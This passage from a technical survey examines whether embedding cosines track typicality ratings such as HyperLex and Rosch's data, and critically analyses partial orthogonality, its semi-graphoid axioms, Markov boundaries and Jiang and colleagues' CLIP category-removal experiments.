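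On average, people's ratings agreed with WordNet. Noun pairs that WordNet lists as hyponym and hypernym had average ratings between 8.0 and 8.6, compared with 3.3 for co-hyponyms and 0.6 for unrelated nouns. The average rose with distance, from 7.99 for direct links to 8.62 for pairs four or more links apart. People readily say that something is an animal, whereas the probe of Cao and colleagues did worse on distant hypernyms. For verbs, the average fell with distance, from 7.49 to 5.12.

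### How embeddings score on HyperLex

Vulić and colleagues computed rank correlations between these ratings and a range of measures:

| Measure | All pairs | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine in skip-gram | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Cosine in Paragram+CF | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Order embeddings | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wu-Palmer similarity in WordNet | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Word frequency | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
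| One person with the mean of the others | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Paragram+CF is a set of word vectors adjusted with a database of paraphrases and with rules that push antonyms apart. It correlates well (0.74) with the similarity ratings in the SimLex-999 dataset. But two things can be similar without one being a type of the other. People gave "mouse" and "rat" 7.78 for similarity, but only 2.22 for whether a mouse is a type of rat. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so it can't match people's ratings of both "beer" as a type of beverage (9.25) and "beverage" as a type of beer (0.67).

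Wu-Palmer similarity is symmetric too, which helps explain why it scores so low even though it is computed from WordNet. It can also rank a pair of co-hyponyms above a word and its distant hypernym.

The order embeddings' result is harder to explain, since they were trained on WordNet's links and their geometry has a direction. The scoring formula may be part of the problem. It adds up the coordinates in which the two words are in the right order and ignores those in which they are in the wrong order, which are the ones training penalises.

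Word frequency beat everything in the table except Paragram+CF and the human raters. Vulić and colleagues suggest this is because people mention typical members more often. But their formula is 1 − freq(X)/freq(Y), so when Y is "animal", it ranks a rare X above a common one. Their explanation therefore can't account for the formula's success. It more likely succeeds by picking out pairs in which Y is a general word.

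This points to a wider problem with reading HyperLex scores as evidence about typicality. Suppose a method answers only yes or no, and says yes to exactly the fraction $p$ of pairs with the highest ratings. If we ignore ties among the ratings, its rank correlation with them is

$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.87 when $p$ is one half. In HyperLex, 52 per cent of the pairs have a rating of 6 or more. A method could therefore match the human raters without distinguishing a cat from a crab.

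Vulić and colleagues also ran a stricter check on 940 pairs that WordNet lists as hyponym and hypernym and that people rated 7 or higher. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.09 for frequency, 0.05 for order embeddings and 0.16 for the best measure, a variant of SLQS. These correlations are very weak, though the narrow range of ratings lowers any correlation. Comparing frequencies still identified the hypernym correctly in 76 per cent of the same pairs, so a measure can predict fairly well which word is the hypernym even when it barely tracks how highly people rate the pair.

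More recent embeddings trained for hierarchy do better on the full set. Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, report a more accurate reconstruction of WordNet and a closer correlation with HyperLex. Their measure of how far one word's subspace lies inside another's runs from 0 to 1, so it can express degrees of membership. But a link in WordNet is either present or absent, so training on these links gives no reason to place "crab" less fully inside "animal" than "cat". The closer correlation with HyperLex could therefore come entirely from better separation of members from non-members.

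### Typicality in language models

Shani and colleagues tested typicality directly. The items they used for clustering come with ratings: 48 items from a 1973 study by Rosch, 552 from the 1975 study and 449 from McCloskey and Glucksberg. They correlated the ratings with cosines for 33 sets of vectors. These are some of the rank correlations for the fixed input vectors:

| Vectors | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg |
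|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| CLIP's text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The old static vectors did best on the two larger sets. CLIP's 0.53 is based on only 48 items, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. That figure also comes from the vectors that enter CLIP's text encoder, whereas Jiang and colleagues use the final text vectors.

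Splitting words into pieces may explain some of the gap. Llama's tokeniser splits an item into 2.2 pieces on average, and averaging the pieces is a crude way to represent a word. But Gemma's tokeniser splits items no more than BERT's does, and Gemma still scored lower.

Vectors from inside the network mostly did worse. In the layer where clustering worked best, the correlations fell to between 0.06 and 0.15 for the same CLIP model and to between −0.12 and 0.15 for BERT. Shani and colleagues conclude that the layers that best separate categories preserve typicality poorly. T5 is one exception, since its correlations stayed at about 0.2. They chose each layer for its clustering, so another layer might have given higher correlations.

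The paper is unclear about what the cosines compare. Its main text describes the cosine between an item and its category word, as with "robin" and "bird", while the captions of its tables describe the cosine between an item and the centre of its category. These are different tests. For vectors $x_i$ of length 1 with mean $m$, the second is

$$\cos(x_i, m) = \frac{1}{\lVert m\rVert}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

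so it ranks items by their average similarity to all $n$ members, which is close to the idea of Rosch and Mervis. The first depends on how people use the word "bird" itself.

A more serious weakness is that the correlations seem to pool all the categories in a dataset. For the set of 552 items, the tables mark a correlation of 0.084 as significant but not one of 0.082, which matches the significance threshold for a single correlation over all 552 items. Pooling can hide a strong relationship. Suppose an embedding ranks the members of every category perfectly by typicality, but bird words all have higher cosines with "bird" than furniture words have with "furniture". With two such categories of equal size and similar ratings, the pooled rank correlation is only 0.5, and with $k$ such categories whose cosines don't overlap, it is $1/k$. Real categories do overlap, so the effect is smaller,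 but the low correlations may still understate how well cosines track typicality within a category.

The cosines of language models' input vectors barely reflect typicality, but studies of the models' predictions have found clearer evidence that they learn something about it. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, reported a moderate effect. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) put different members into the same prompt and measured the probability of the category word. In every model, the probability rose significantly with typicality in nearly all categories, though much more strongly in some than in others.

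The agreement with human categories is also less certain than it first appears. Shani and colleagues report an average adjusted mutual information of about 0.45 for input vectors, but no model exceeds 0.29 in their table of results by dataset. They conclude that the models' clusters are more efficient than human categories, using a measure that adds the information in the grouping to the spread within each group. This comparison is weak evidence about how people think, because the clusters come from k-means, which minimises that spread by design and so has an advantage over any fixed list of categories.

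### WordNet or people?

An embedding can match WordNet's categories without matching people's typicality judgements, and vice versa. If every bird had a cosine of exactly 0.5 with "bird" and every other word had one below 0.4, a cut-off at 0.45 would reproduce WordNet's classification perfectly, but the cosines would contain no information about typicality. If instead "robin" had a cosine of 0.7 with "bird", "nest" 0.5 and "penguin" 0.3, the embedding would rank the two birds as people do, but no cut-off could include "penguin" and exclude "nest".

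People's ratings sometimes contradict WordNet on direction too. In WordNet, "vision" is a kind of perception, but people gave that pair 3.82 and the reverse 6.25. Among the HyperLex pairs that people rated in both orders, though, 94 per cent got the higher rating in WordNet's direction.

Theories of the geometry disagree about whether membership is graded. Park and colleagues predict that all members of a category project equally onto its concept vector, a direction that represents membership. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) treats an item's typicality as its coordinate along the category's axis. If projections decreased from "robin" to "penguin", that would count against the first theory and support the second.

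The right standard therefore depends on the claim. A test of whether embeddings encode "is a kind of" should use WordNet, because that relation is transitive and does not come in degrees. Scoring against typicality ratings would penalise an embedding for representing a penguin as fully a bird. WordNet is also the right source of labels for comparing cosines within and between categories, provided the experimenter leaves out items such as bookends, whose membership people disagree about.

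Testing whether a higher cosine means a better member requires human ratings, because WordNet doesn't grade membership. The experimenter should correlate cosines with ratings separately for each category and control for word frequency. HyperLex is suitable only if the analysis is limited to true hyponym pairs, with the hyponym first and the category second. Otherwise the score will mostly reflect easy distinctions, such as telling a cat from a chimney.

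## What is partial orthogonality, and why might it express independence of meaning?

The second test concerns why two words are alike rather than how alike they are. Suppose someone is guessing the word "eggplant". The hint "tomato" helps because it suggests a vegetable. But if the guesser already knows that the word names a vegetable, "tomato" is no further help. Jiang and colleagues therefore call "eggplant" and "tomato" semantically independent given "vegetable". Partial orthogonality is the geometric counterpart of semantic independence.

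### Projections and residuals

The projection of a vector $a$ onto a vector $c$ is the multiple of $c$ that lies closest to $a$. The residual is what is left of $a$ after subtracting it:

$$r_a = a - \frac{a \cdot c}{c \cdot c}\, c$$

The residual is always at right angles to $c$. Two vectors $a$ and $b$ are partially orthogonal given $c$ if their residuals are also at right angles to each other, so that $r_a \cdot r_b = 0$.

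In an invented example, the vectors are $(1,0,0)$ for "vegetable", $(1,1,0)$ for "eggplant" and $(1,0,1)$ for "tomato". The first coordinate represents being a vegetable, the second what is specific to eggplants, and the third what is specific to tomatoes. The cosine of "eggplant" and "tomato" is $1/(\sqrt2 \times \sqrt2) = 0.5$. Both have the projection $(1,0,0)$ onto "vegetable", and subtracting it leaves the residuals $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The cosine of the residuals is 0, so the two words are partially orthogonal given "vegetable".

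Real eggplants and tomatoes share more than that. For example, both are nightshades. If we add a fourth coordinate for this, the vectors become $(1,0,0,0)$ for "vegetable", $(1,1,0,1)$ for "eggplant" and $(1,0,1,1)$ for "tomato". The cosine of "eggplant" and "tomato" is now $2/3$. Removing "vegetable" leaves $(0,1,0,1)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, which have a cosine of 0.5, so independence fails. It returns if we also remove a vector for "nightshade", $(0,0,0,1)$.

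To remove several words at once, write their vectors as the columns of a matrix $C$. If none of them is a combination of the others, the residual is

$$r_a = a - C\,(C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top a$$

This subtracts the projection onto the span of the words' vectors, meaning all the vectors one can build by scaling and adding them. Subtracting a separate projection for each word would count any overlap between the vectors twice. Similarly, a set of words $A$ is partially orthogonal to a set $B$ given $C$ if the residual of every word in $A$ is at right angles to that of every word in $B$.

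### Partial correlation in geometric form

With one conditioning vector, the cosine of the residuals depends only on the three original cosines. Writing $\rho_{ab}$ for $\cos(a,b)$,

$$\cos(r_a, r_b) = \frac{\rho_{ab} - \rho_{ac}\,\rho_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ac}^2)(1-\rho_{bc}^2)}}$$

So $a$ and $b$ are partially orthogonal given $c$ exactly when $\rho_{ab} = \rho_{ac}\,\rho_{bc}$. In the first example, "eggplant" and "tomato" each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt2$ with "vegetable", and the product of these two cosines is 0.5, which equals the cosine between "eggplant" and "tomato".

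The formula shows how much of two words' similarity a category word can explain. Suppose that "eggplant" and "tomato" have a cosine of 0.5. If each has a cosine of 0.6 with "vegetable", the residual cosine is $(0.5 - 0.36)/0.64 \approx 0.22$. If each has a cosine of 0.3 with "vegetable", it is 0.45. A category word that has a low cosine with its members therefore leaves their similarity almost intact, even if they are good examples of the category.

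In statistics, the same formula is called partial correlation. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading skill because both increase with age. To remove the effect of age, we predict each quantity from age by linear regression and correlate the prediction errors. If we subtract each quantity's average and write the result as a vector with one entry per child, then the correlation of two quantities is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, regression on age is projection onto the age vector, and the prediction errors are the residuals. In an embedding, the coordinates take the place of the children. But they are not independent observations from a population, so the usual significance tests for partial correlation don't apply.

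*The neighborhood lattice for encoding partial correlations in a Hilbert space* (2017) gives an equivalent condition in terms of regression. The vectors of $a$ and $b$ are partially orthogonal given $C$ exactly when the best prediction of $b$, as a combination of $a$ and the vectors in $C$, has a coefficient of zero on $a$. For example, if "eggplant" and "tomato" are partially orthogonal given "vegetable", then "eggplant" doesn't help predict "tomato" once "vegetable" is included.

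$X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ if, once $Z$ is known, $X$ gives no further information about $Y$. Zero partial correlation is a different condition, though *Learning general conditional independence structures via the neighbourhood lattice* (Amini, Aragam and Zhou, 2022) shows that the two agree for variables with a joint normal distribution. The paper describes partial orthogonality as the weaker condition in general, but neither condition implies the other. To see that conditional independence doesn't imply partial orthogonality, let $Z$ be a standard normal variable, and let $X$ and $Y$ each equal $Z^2$ plus independent noise. Given $Z$, only the noise is left, so $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent. But a straight line through the origin can't predict $Z^2$ from $Z$, so regression on $Z$ removes nothing and the residuals stay correlated. Likewise, subtracting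 the direction of "vegetable" removes only what vegetables share along that one direction.

Removing a vector can also create a relation between words that had none. Let "river" be $(1,0)$, "money" $(0,1)$ and "bank" $(1,1)$. "River" and "money" are at right angles, but after removing "bank", their residuals are $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$, which have a cosine of $-1$. Similarly, *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) explains that two independent causes become dependent once one learns of an effect they share. For example, if the grass is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

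### The argument from axioms

None of this shows that partial orthogonality has anything to do with meaning. Semantic independence is hard to define directly, because a word is not a random variable and nobody has specified the probability distribution that "given" would refer to. Jiang and colleagues therefore argue indirectly:

1. Any sensible notion of semantic independence obeys certain axioms.
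2. If the algebra of embeddings encodes semantic independence, the algebraic relation that does so must obey the same axioms.
3. Partial orthogonality obeys them.

Partial orthogonality is therefore a natural candidate for the encoding. Ordinary orthogonality can't do the job, because it has no counterpart to "given vegetable".

There are four basic axioms. Below, $A \perp B \mid C$ means that $A$ is independent of $B$ given $C$, and $BD$ means the words of $B$ and $D$ taken together.

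| Axiom | Formula | Example, with "vegetable" already known |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If $A \perp B \mid C$, then $B \perp A \mid C$ | If "tomato" is no help in guessing "eggplant", then "eggplant" is no help in guessing "tomato" |
| Decomposition | If $A \perp BD \mid C$, then $A \perp B \mid C$ and $A \perp D \mid C$ | If "tomato" and "carrot" together are no help in guessing "eggplant", neither is any help alone |
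| Weak union | If $A \perp BD \mid C$, then $A \perp B \mid CD$ | If "tomato" and "carrot" together are no help, learning "carrot" doesn't make "tomato" helpful |
| Contraction | If $A \perp B \mid C$ and $A \perp D \mid BC$, then $A \perp BD \mid C$ | If "tomato" is no help, and "carrot" is no help after "tomato", the two together are no help |

Pearl and colleagues trace these axioms to the statistician Philip Dawid and say that almost every formal treatment of dependence shares them. They consider weak union and contraction the core of the system. Together, these two mean that learning an irrelevant fact should not change which other facts are relevant. *Stable Independance and Complexity of Representation* (2012) reports a proof that none of the four axioms follows from the others. A relation that satisfies all four is called a semi-graphoid.

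Partial orthogonality is one. Symmetry holds because $r_a \cdot r_b = r_b \cdot r_a$, and decomposition holds because the definition requires a right angle for every pair of words. For weak union, suppose that $r_a$ is at right angles to both $r_b$ and $r_d$. Removing $d$ as well changes $r_b$ only by a multiple of $r_d$ and leaves $r_a$ unchanged, so $r_a$ and the new $r_b$ are still at right angles. Contraction follows from the same steps in reverse. If $r_a$ is at right angles to $r_b$, and also to $r_d$ minus some multiple of $r_b$, then $r_a$ is at right angles to $r_d$.

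### What the axioms leave open

A relation must obey the axioms to encode semantic independence, but obeying them isn't sufficient, because many other relations obey them too. Pearl and colleagues list as examples partial correlation and separation in a graph, where $C$ blocks every path from $A$ to $B$. *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors* (2010) proves that the axioms hold for the independence relation derived from any measure in a broad class.

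Some of these relations have nothing to do with meaning. For example, we could call $A$ and $B$ independent given $C$ if every letter that occurs in both $A$ and $B$ also occurs in $C$. This relation satisfies all four axioms. Contraction holds because any letter shared by $A$ and $D$ must occur in $B$ or $C$, by the second condition. If it occurs in $B$, then $A$ and $B$ share it, so it also occurs in $C$, by the first. As in the original example, "eggplant" and "tomato" are independent given "vegetable", because the only letters they share are "a" and "t", which both occur in "vegetable".

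We also can't use the axioms to distinguish a good embedding from a useless one. The proof above doesn't depend on what the vectors stand for, so partial orthogonality would still satisfy the axioms if we assigned the vectors to words at random.

The axioms also don't single out one geometry for a given model. In the first example, adding the third coordinate of every vector to its second leaves "vegetable" and "eggplant" unchanged but turns "tomato" into $(1,1,1)$. The residuals given "vegetable" are now $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, with a cosine of 0.71. Partial orthogonality satisfies the axioms both before and after the change, but "eggplant" and "tomato" are partially orthogonal given "vegetable" only before it. If these were unembedding vectors, the rest of the network could offset the change without altering any prediction.

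Partial orthogonality also obeys composition, a rule that semantic independence may break. Under this rule, if $A$ is independent of $B$ and of $D$ separately, it is independent of the two together. Partial orthogonality always satisfies the rule because it is defined by comparing words only in pairs. But "hot" and "dog" might each help little in guessing "mustard", while the two together are a strong hint. Amini and colleagues note that conditional independence in probability doesn't always obey composition either.

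A practical difficulty is that real vectors are almost never exactly at right angles, so an experimenter has to treat small cosines as zero, and the approximate relation no longer obeys the axioms. Suppose that "eggplant" has a cosine of 0.09 with "lorry" and $-0.09$ with "truck", while "lorry" and "truck" have a cosine of 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.1, "eggplant" counts as independent of both. By weak union, it should still be independent of "lorry" given "truck". But the residual cosine is

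$$\frac{0.09 + 0.081}{\sqrt{(1-0.0081)(1-0.81)}} \approx 0.39$$

The vectors for "lorry" and "truck" are so close that removing one from the other leaves only a short residual, which magnifies the small difference between their cosines with "eggplant".

A small cosine between residuals is also weak evidence by itself, because most pairs of vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) treats this near-orthogonality as a form of semantic independence that the space has without any training, and locates meaning in the departures from it. If that is right, nearly orthogonal residuals are informative only if the original vectors were not nearly orthogonal and removing some other word would not have had the same effect.

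The axioms are therefore a reason to test partial orthogonality, but not evidence about the result. Jiang and colleagues use them to arrive at a definition, which they then test on CLIP's vectors.

### Markov boundaries

In the nightshade example, removing "vegetable" alone did not make "eggplant" and "tomato" independent, but removing "vegetable" and "nightshade" together did. We can also ask which words we must remove to make "eggplant" partially orthogonal to the rest of the vocabulary. A set of words that achieves this is a Markov boundary of "eggplant" if no word can be dropped from it. Such a set would list the words through which the rest of the vocabulary is connected to "eggplant".

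In the small example, the boundary of "eggplant" is exactly "vegetable" and "nightshade". This works because the four vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a combination of the others. Amini and colleagues prove that for linearly independent vectors, partial orthogonality obeys not only composition but also a further axiom called intersection:

$$A \perp B \mid CD \ \text{ and } \ A \perp D \mid BC \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A \perp BD \mid C$$

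The intersection axiom guarantees that every word has only one Markov boundary, but it fails when vectors overlap too much. Suppose that "eggplant" and its British name "aubergine" have the same vector, and that "moussaka" is close to both. Removing "eggplant" leaves nothing of "aubergine", so "moussaka" is partially orthogonal to "aubergine" given "eggplant", and likewise to "eggplant" given "aubergine". The axiom would then imply that "moussaka" is orthogonal to both words, even though it is close to them. "Moussaka" therefore has two possible Markov boundaries, one containing "eggplant" and the other containing "aubergine".

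*Mixed orthogonality graphs for continuous-time stationary processes* (2023) gives a condition under which intersection holds. The span of $B$ and $C$ and the span of $D$ and $C$ must overlap only in the span of $C$. Identical vectors violate this condition, and so do most large vocabularies, because at most $d$ vectors can be linearly independent in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a model may have tens of thousands of words in one or two thousand dimensions.

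With so many words, exact boundaries become useless. Suppose that the vector $t$ of a target word is a combination of the other words' vectors, $t = \sum_i c_i u_i$, and that $M$ is a Markov boundary of it. Taking residuals given $M$ on both sides gives $r_t = \sum_i c_i r_i$. Since $r_t$ must be at right angles to every $r_i$,

$$\lVert r_t \rVert^2 = \sum_i c_i \,(r_t \cdot r_i) = 0$$

The residual of the target is therefore zero, so $t$ lies in the span of $M$. With an exact boundary, the residual of "eggplant" is orthogonal to the remaining words only because it is the zero vector.

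In the plane, for instance, let the target be $(1,1)$ and the other words $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,2)$. No single word is enough, but any two of the three span the plane and so form a Markov boundary. More generally, if the vectors in $d$ dimensions are in general position, meaning that no $d$ of them are linearly dependent, every set of $d$ other words is a Markov boundary of the target and no smaller set is. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, any 2,048 other words would therefore form a boundary for "eggplant", even if they were unrelated to eggplants.

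The standard way of finding a boundary fails for the same reason. Amini and colleagues describe this procedure, Grow-Shrink, in two phases. The first starts from an empty set and adds every word that is not yet independent of the target given the current set, repeating until no such word is left. The second drops each chosen word that is independent of the target given the others. For a vocabulary of $n$ words, this takes on the order of $n^2$ checks, instead of one for each of the $2^n$ possible sets. The procedure is correct as long as intersection, composition and the four basic axioms hold. With real embeddings, hardly any cosine is exactly zero, so the first phase would add almost the whole vocabulary at once. The second would then drop words until only about 2,048 remained, and which ones survived would depend on the order in which it checked them.

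### A boundary that holds on average

Jiang and colleagues respond by relaxing the definition. Their generalised Markov boundary does not need to make the target orthogonal to every other word, only to the other words on average. For a target $t$ and a set $M$, let $R$ be all the words apart from $t$ and those in $M$. The requirement is

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{u \in R} \cos(r_t, r_u) = 0$$

where all the residuals are taken given $M$, and $M$ should again be minimal. Unlike an exact boundary, such a set can be small, because it doesn't have to span the target.

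The weaker condition can hold even when the residual cosines are large, because positive and negative values can cancel. For example, the mean is zero if the residual cosine is 0.4 for half the vocabulary and $-0.4$ for the other half. In that case "eggplant" would still depend strongly on every remaining word.

The condition is also sensitive to the direction that all embeddings share. Suppose the embeddings of $n$ words are centred, so that they add up to zero, and all have length 1. The cosines of any word with all the others then add up to $-1$, so their mean is $-1/(n-1)$. For 10,000 words, this is about $-0.0001$, and the empty set is practically a generalised boundary of every word. In raw embeddings, most cosines are positive, and $M$ can bring the mean close to zero just by removing the shared direction. If the mean vector of the vocabulary lies in the span of $M$, the residuals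 add up to zero for any target, and their average inner product with the target's residual is close to zero. A mean near zero is therefore not enough to show that $M$ contains the right words. An experimenter also has to check whether these words are related to the target, and whether random words would bring the mean as close to zero.

Finding such a set is a further problem, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words has far too many subsets to try. Jiang and colleagues therefore search approximately, within a shortlist of candidates. A search of this kind can run as follows:

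1. Choose some words at random, remove their span from every vector, and compute the cosine between the target's residual and that of each other word.
2. Repeat this with new random words, average the results, and keep the $K$ words with the highest averages. These words stay close to the target even without much of the shared direction.
3. For each subset of the $K$ words, remove its span from all the vectors and compute the mean cosine between the target's residual and those of the words outside the subset.
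4. Choose the subset with the mean closest to zero, and prefer a smaller subset if two do about equally well.

With $K = 10$, there are only 1,023 non-empty subsets to try. But the result depends on the shortlist, which can leave out words that belong in the boundary. Pearl and colleagues show that in causal graphs, the set that shields a variable from all the others can include variables unrelated to it, namely the other causes of its effects. The same can happen with vectors. Let "river" be $(1,0,0)$, "money" $(0,1,0)$ and "bank" $(1,1,1)$. The Markov boundary of "river" contains both "bank" and "money", because projecting out "bank" creates a relation between "river" and "money". Since "money" has a cosine of 0 with "river", a shortlist based on similarity would probably miss it.

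### Embeddings that preserve independence

Jiang and colleagues study whether an embedding can represent independence correctly, using ordinary random variables, whose conditional independences are well defined. They call an assignment of vectors to variables independence preserving if $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $C$ whenever the vectors of $A$ and $B$ are partially orthogonal given those of $C$. The assignment is faithful if the converse also holds, so that every conditional independence corresponds to a partial orthogonality.

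They prove that independence preserving embeddings exist for a wide class of distributions, including those that give every combination of values a positive probability. The construction starts from a graph that links two variables if each belongs to the other's Markov boundary. Let $G$ be the matrix that has a 1 for each linked pair and zeros elsewhere, and choose vectors whose inner products are the entries of

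$$(I + \varepsilon G)^{-1}$$

for a small number $\varepsilon$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Such vectors exist because this matrix has only positive eigenvalues when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

Suppose, for example, that "vegetable" has a link to "eggplant" and another to "tomato", with no link between the two plants. With the variables in that order and $\varepsilon = -0.5$, the inner products are

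$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

"Eggplant" and "tomato" have a cosine of $0.5/1.5 \approx 0.33$, and each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with "vegetable". Since $0.58^2 \approx 0.33$, the two are partially orthogonal given "vegetable", as they should be.

The construction works in general because removing a set $C$ amounts to deleting its variables from the graph. If $G'$ is the matrix of the remaining graph, the inner products of the residuals are the entries of

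$$(I + \varepsilon G')^{-1} = I - \varepsilon G' + \varepsilon^2 G'^2 - \dots$$

The entry of $G'^k$ for two variables counts the routes of $k$ links between them. If $C$ blocks every route, all the terms are zero and the residuals are orthogonal. Otherwise, the shortest remaining routes give a term that later terms can't cancel when $\varepsilon$ is small, so the residuals are not orthogonal. Partial orthogonality therefore matches separation in the graph, and separation implies conditional independence if all probabilities are positive.

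The embedding is not always faithful, because some distributions have independences that no graph of this kind can show. No vectors can represent the independences of a distribution that violates the composition rule. Suppose that two fair coins determine a third variable, which usually records whether they match but is occasionally wrong. Any two of the three variables are independent, but each depends on the other two together. Vectors cannot reproduce this pattern, because if every pair were at right angles, each vector would also be at right angles to every combination of the other two.

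The construction also needs $n$ dimensions for $n$ variables, because its vectors are linearly independent. A vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10,000 dimensions. If the space has only $d < n$ dimensions, projecting out any $d$ linearly independent vectors reduces all the others to zero, which makes every remaining pair partially orthogonal. For the embedding to preserve independence, the remaining variables would then have to be independent of one another given any such $d$ variables, and few distributions have this property.

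Jiang and colleagues therefore also consider approximate versions, made by projecting the vectors onto a random space with fewer dimensions. Random projection roughly preserves inner products, so residuals that were at right angles remain nearly so. The number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of variables, but exponentially with the size of the Markov boundaries. If each extra word in a boundary doubled the number of dimensions, boundaries of twenty words would multiply it by about a million. The result is therefore useful only if most words have very small boundaries, and it isn't known whether they do.

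These theorems describe what vectors can represent, but they provide little evidence about what training produces. The construction requires knowing the Markov boundaries in advance, and neither word2vec's nor CLIP's training objective rewards right angles between residuals.

It is also unclear which distribution a word embedding should preserve. One candidate has a variable for each word that records whether the word occurs in a given passage. "Eggplant" and "tomato" appear in many of the same recipes, so their variables would probably remain dependent even given the variable for "vegetable". An embedding that preserved this distribution perfectly would then contradict the intuition that motivated the test.

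Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) impose the correspondence deliberately in *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap*. Their system, CausalBridge, suggests names for unlabelled measurements, such as the data channels in a car. It first infers from the measurements which variables cause which. It then adjusts a vector for each unnamed variable so that, among other things, the cosine between two residuals matches the dependence that remains between the two variables given their causes. A language model then turns each vector into a name. With half the names hidden, CausalBridge was 2.2 times as accurate on the car data as the best competing method. But Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder and trained the rest of the system for this task, so its success doesn't show that the correspondence holds in ordinary embeddings.

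## Does removing the category word's vector remove the similarity within the category?

Jiang and colleagues looked for partial orthogonality in vectors not trained to have it. They used CLIP's text vectors, scaled to length 1, for the 49,815 distinct words of the Brown corpus, a collection of American texts from 1961. Jiang's doctoral dissertation, *Geometric and Algebraic Structures in Foundation Model Representations* (2025), reports the same experiments with the same numbers.

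### The nine-category test

The main experiment uses nine category words: "vehicle", "animal", "tool", "clothing", "beverage", "science", "furniture", "plant" and "food". For each, Jiang and colleagues chose ten words that WordNet lists as its hyponyms. The vehicles, for example, include "car", "skateboard", "helicopter" and "submarine". For each category word in turn, they removed its direction from the vectors of the other words and recorded how much the average cosine within each category fell. The results form a grid of 81 values, with a row for each word removed and a column for each category.

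Removing the vector of a word that lies close to the whole vocabulary lowers nearly all cosine similarities. To allow for this, the researchers sampled 10,000 embeddings, computed the mean and standard deviation of the falls in similarity between them, and used these to normalise the grid. A score of 2 then means the similarity within a category fell by two standard deviations more than the sample average.

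On average, removing a category word lowered the similarity within its own category more than within the others. Jiang and colleagues discuss one exception, the effect of removing "food" on the beverage words. They attribute it to "food" also meaning nourishment in general, which includes drinks.

They describe the result as a contrast between "intra-category" and "inter-category" words, but every pair in the grid comes from a single category. The grid shows how removing "vehicle" affects the similarity between "car" and "truck", and between "hammer" and "wrench", but not between "car" and "hammer". It therefore can't show whether two vehicles end up any less alike than a vehicle and a tool.

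The word lists are also small, and "iris", "rose", "drill", "table" and "sake" have common meanings outside their categories, as does the category word "plant". The animal list includes both "eagle" and its hypernym "bird", so removing "animal" shouldn't make those two independent even if the theory is right.

### What determines the size of the fall

Jiang and colleagues don't calculate how large a fall to expect, but it follows from the definition of a residual. For vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ of length 1,

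$$r_a \cdot r_b = a \cdot b - (a \cdot c)(b \cdot c)$$

Removing $c$ therefore lowers the inner product by $(a \cdot c)(b \cdot c)$. This amount depends on how close each word is to $c$, but not on how close the two words are to each other.

The same holds for a whole category. Let $\bar p$ be the average cosine between $c$ and the $n$ members, and $s^2$ the sample variance of these cosines. Averaged over all pairs, the inner product falls by

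$$\bar p^{\,2} - \frac{s^2}{n}$$

If ten vehicle words have an average cosine of 0.7 with "vehicle" and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average fall is $0.49 - 0.001 = 0.489$, which is almost exactly the square of the average cosine.

The grid uses cosines rather than inner products, so the lengths of the residuals matter too. When two members have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other and each has a cosine of $p$ with $c$, the cosine falls by

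$$\rho - \frac{\rho - p^2}{1 - p^2} = (1-\rho)\,\frac{p^2}{1-p^2}$$

Suppose that "car" and "boat" have a cosine of 0.8. If each also has a cosine of 0.8 with "vehicle", removing "vehicle" lowers their cosine to $0.16/0.36 \approx 0.44$. If each has a cosine of 0.6 with "beverage", removing "beverage" lowers it only to $0.44/0.64 \approx 0.69$. The pair's original cosine, $\rho$, is the same whichever word one removes, so removing a word closer to both members always produces a larger fall.

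The main pattern in the grid therefore follows whenever the members of a category are closer to their own category word than to the other eight. This condition could have been false, so the test does give some information. But it largely restates the ordinary cosines between words and category words. One could check the condition without removing anything, by comparing the cosine of "car" and "vehicle" with that of "car" and "beverage".

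The beverage result fits this reading. Removing the vector for "food" will lower the similarity of "coffee" and "tea" if "food" has a high cosine with both. The cosines could be high because beverages are a kind of food, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, or because people write about food and drink together, and the similarity would fall by the same amount either way.

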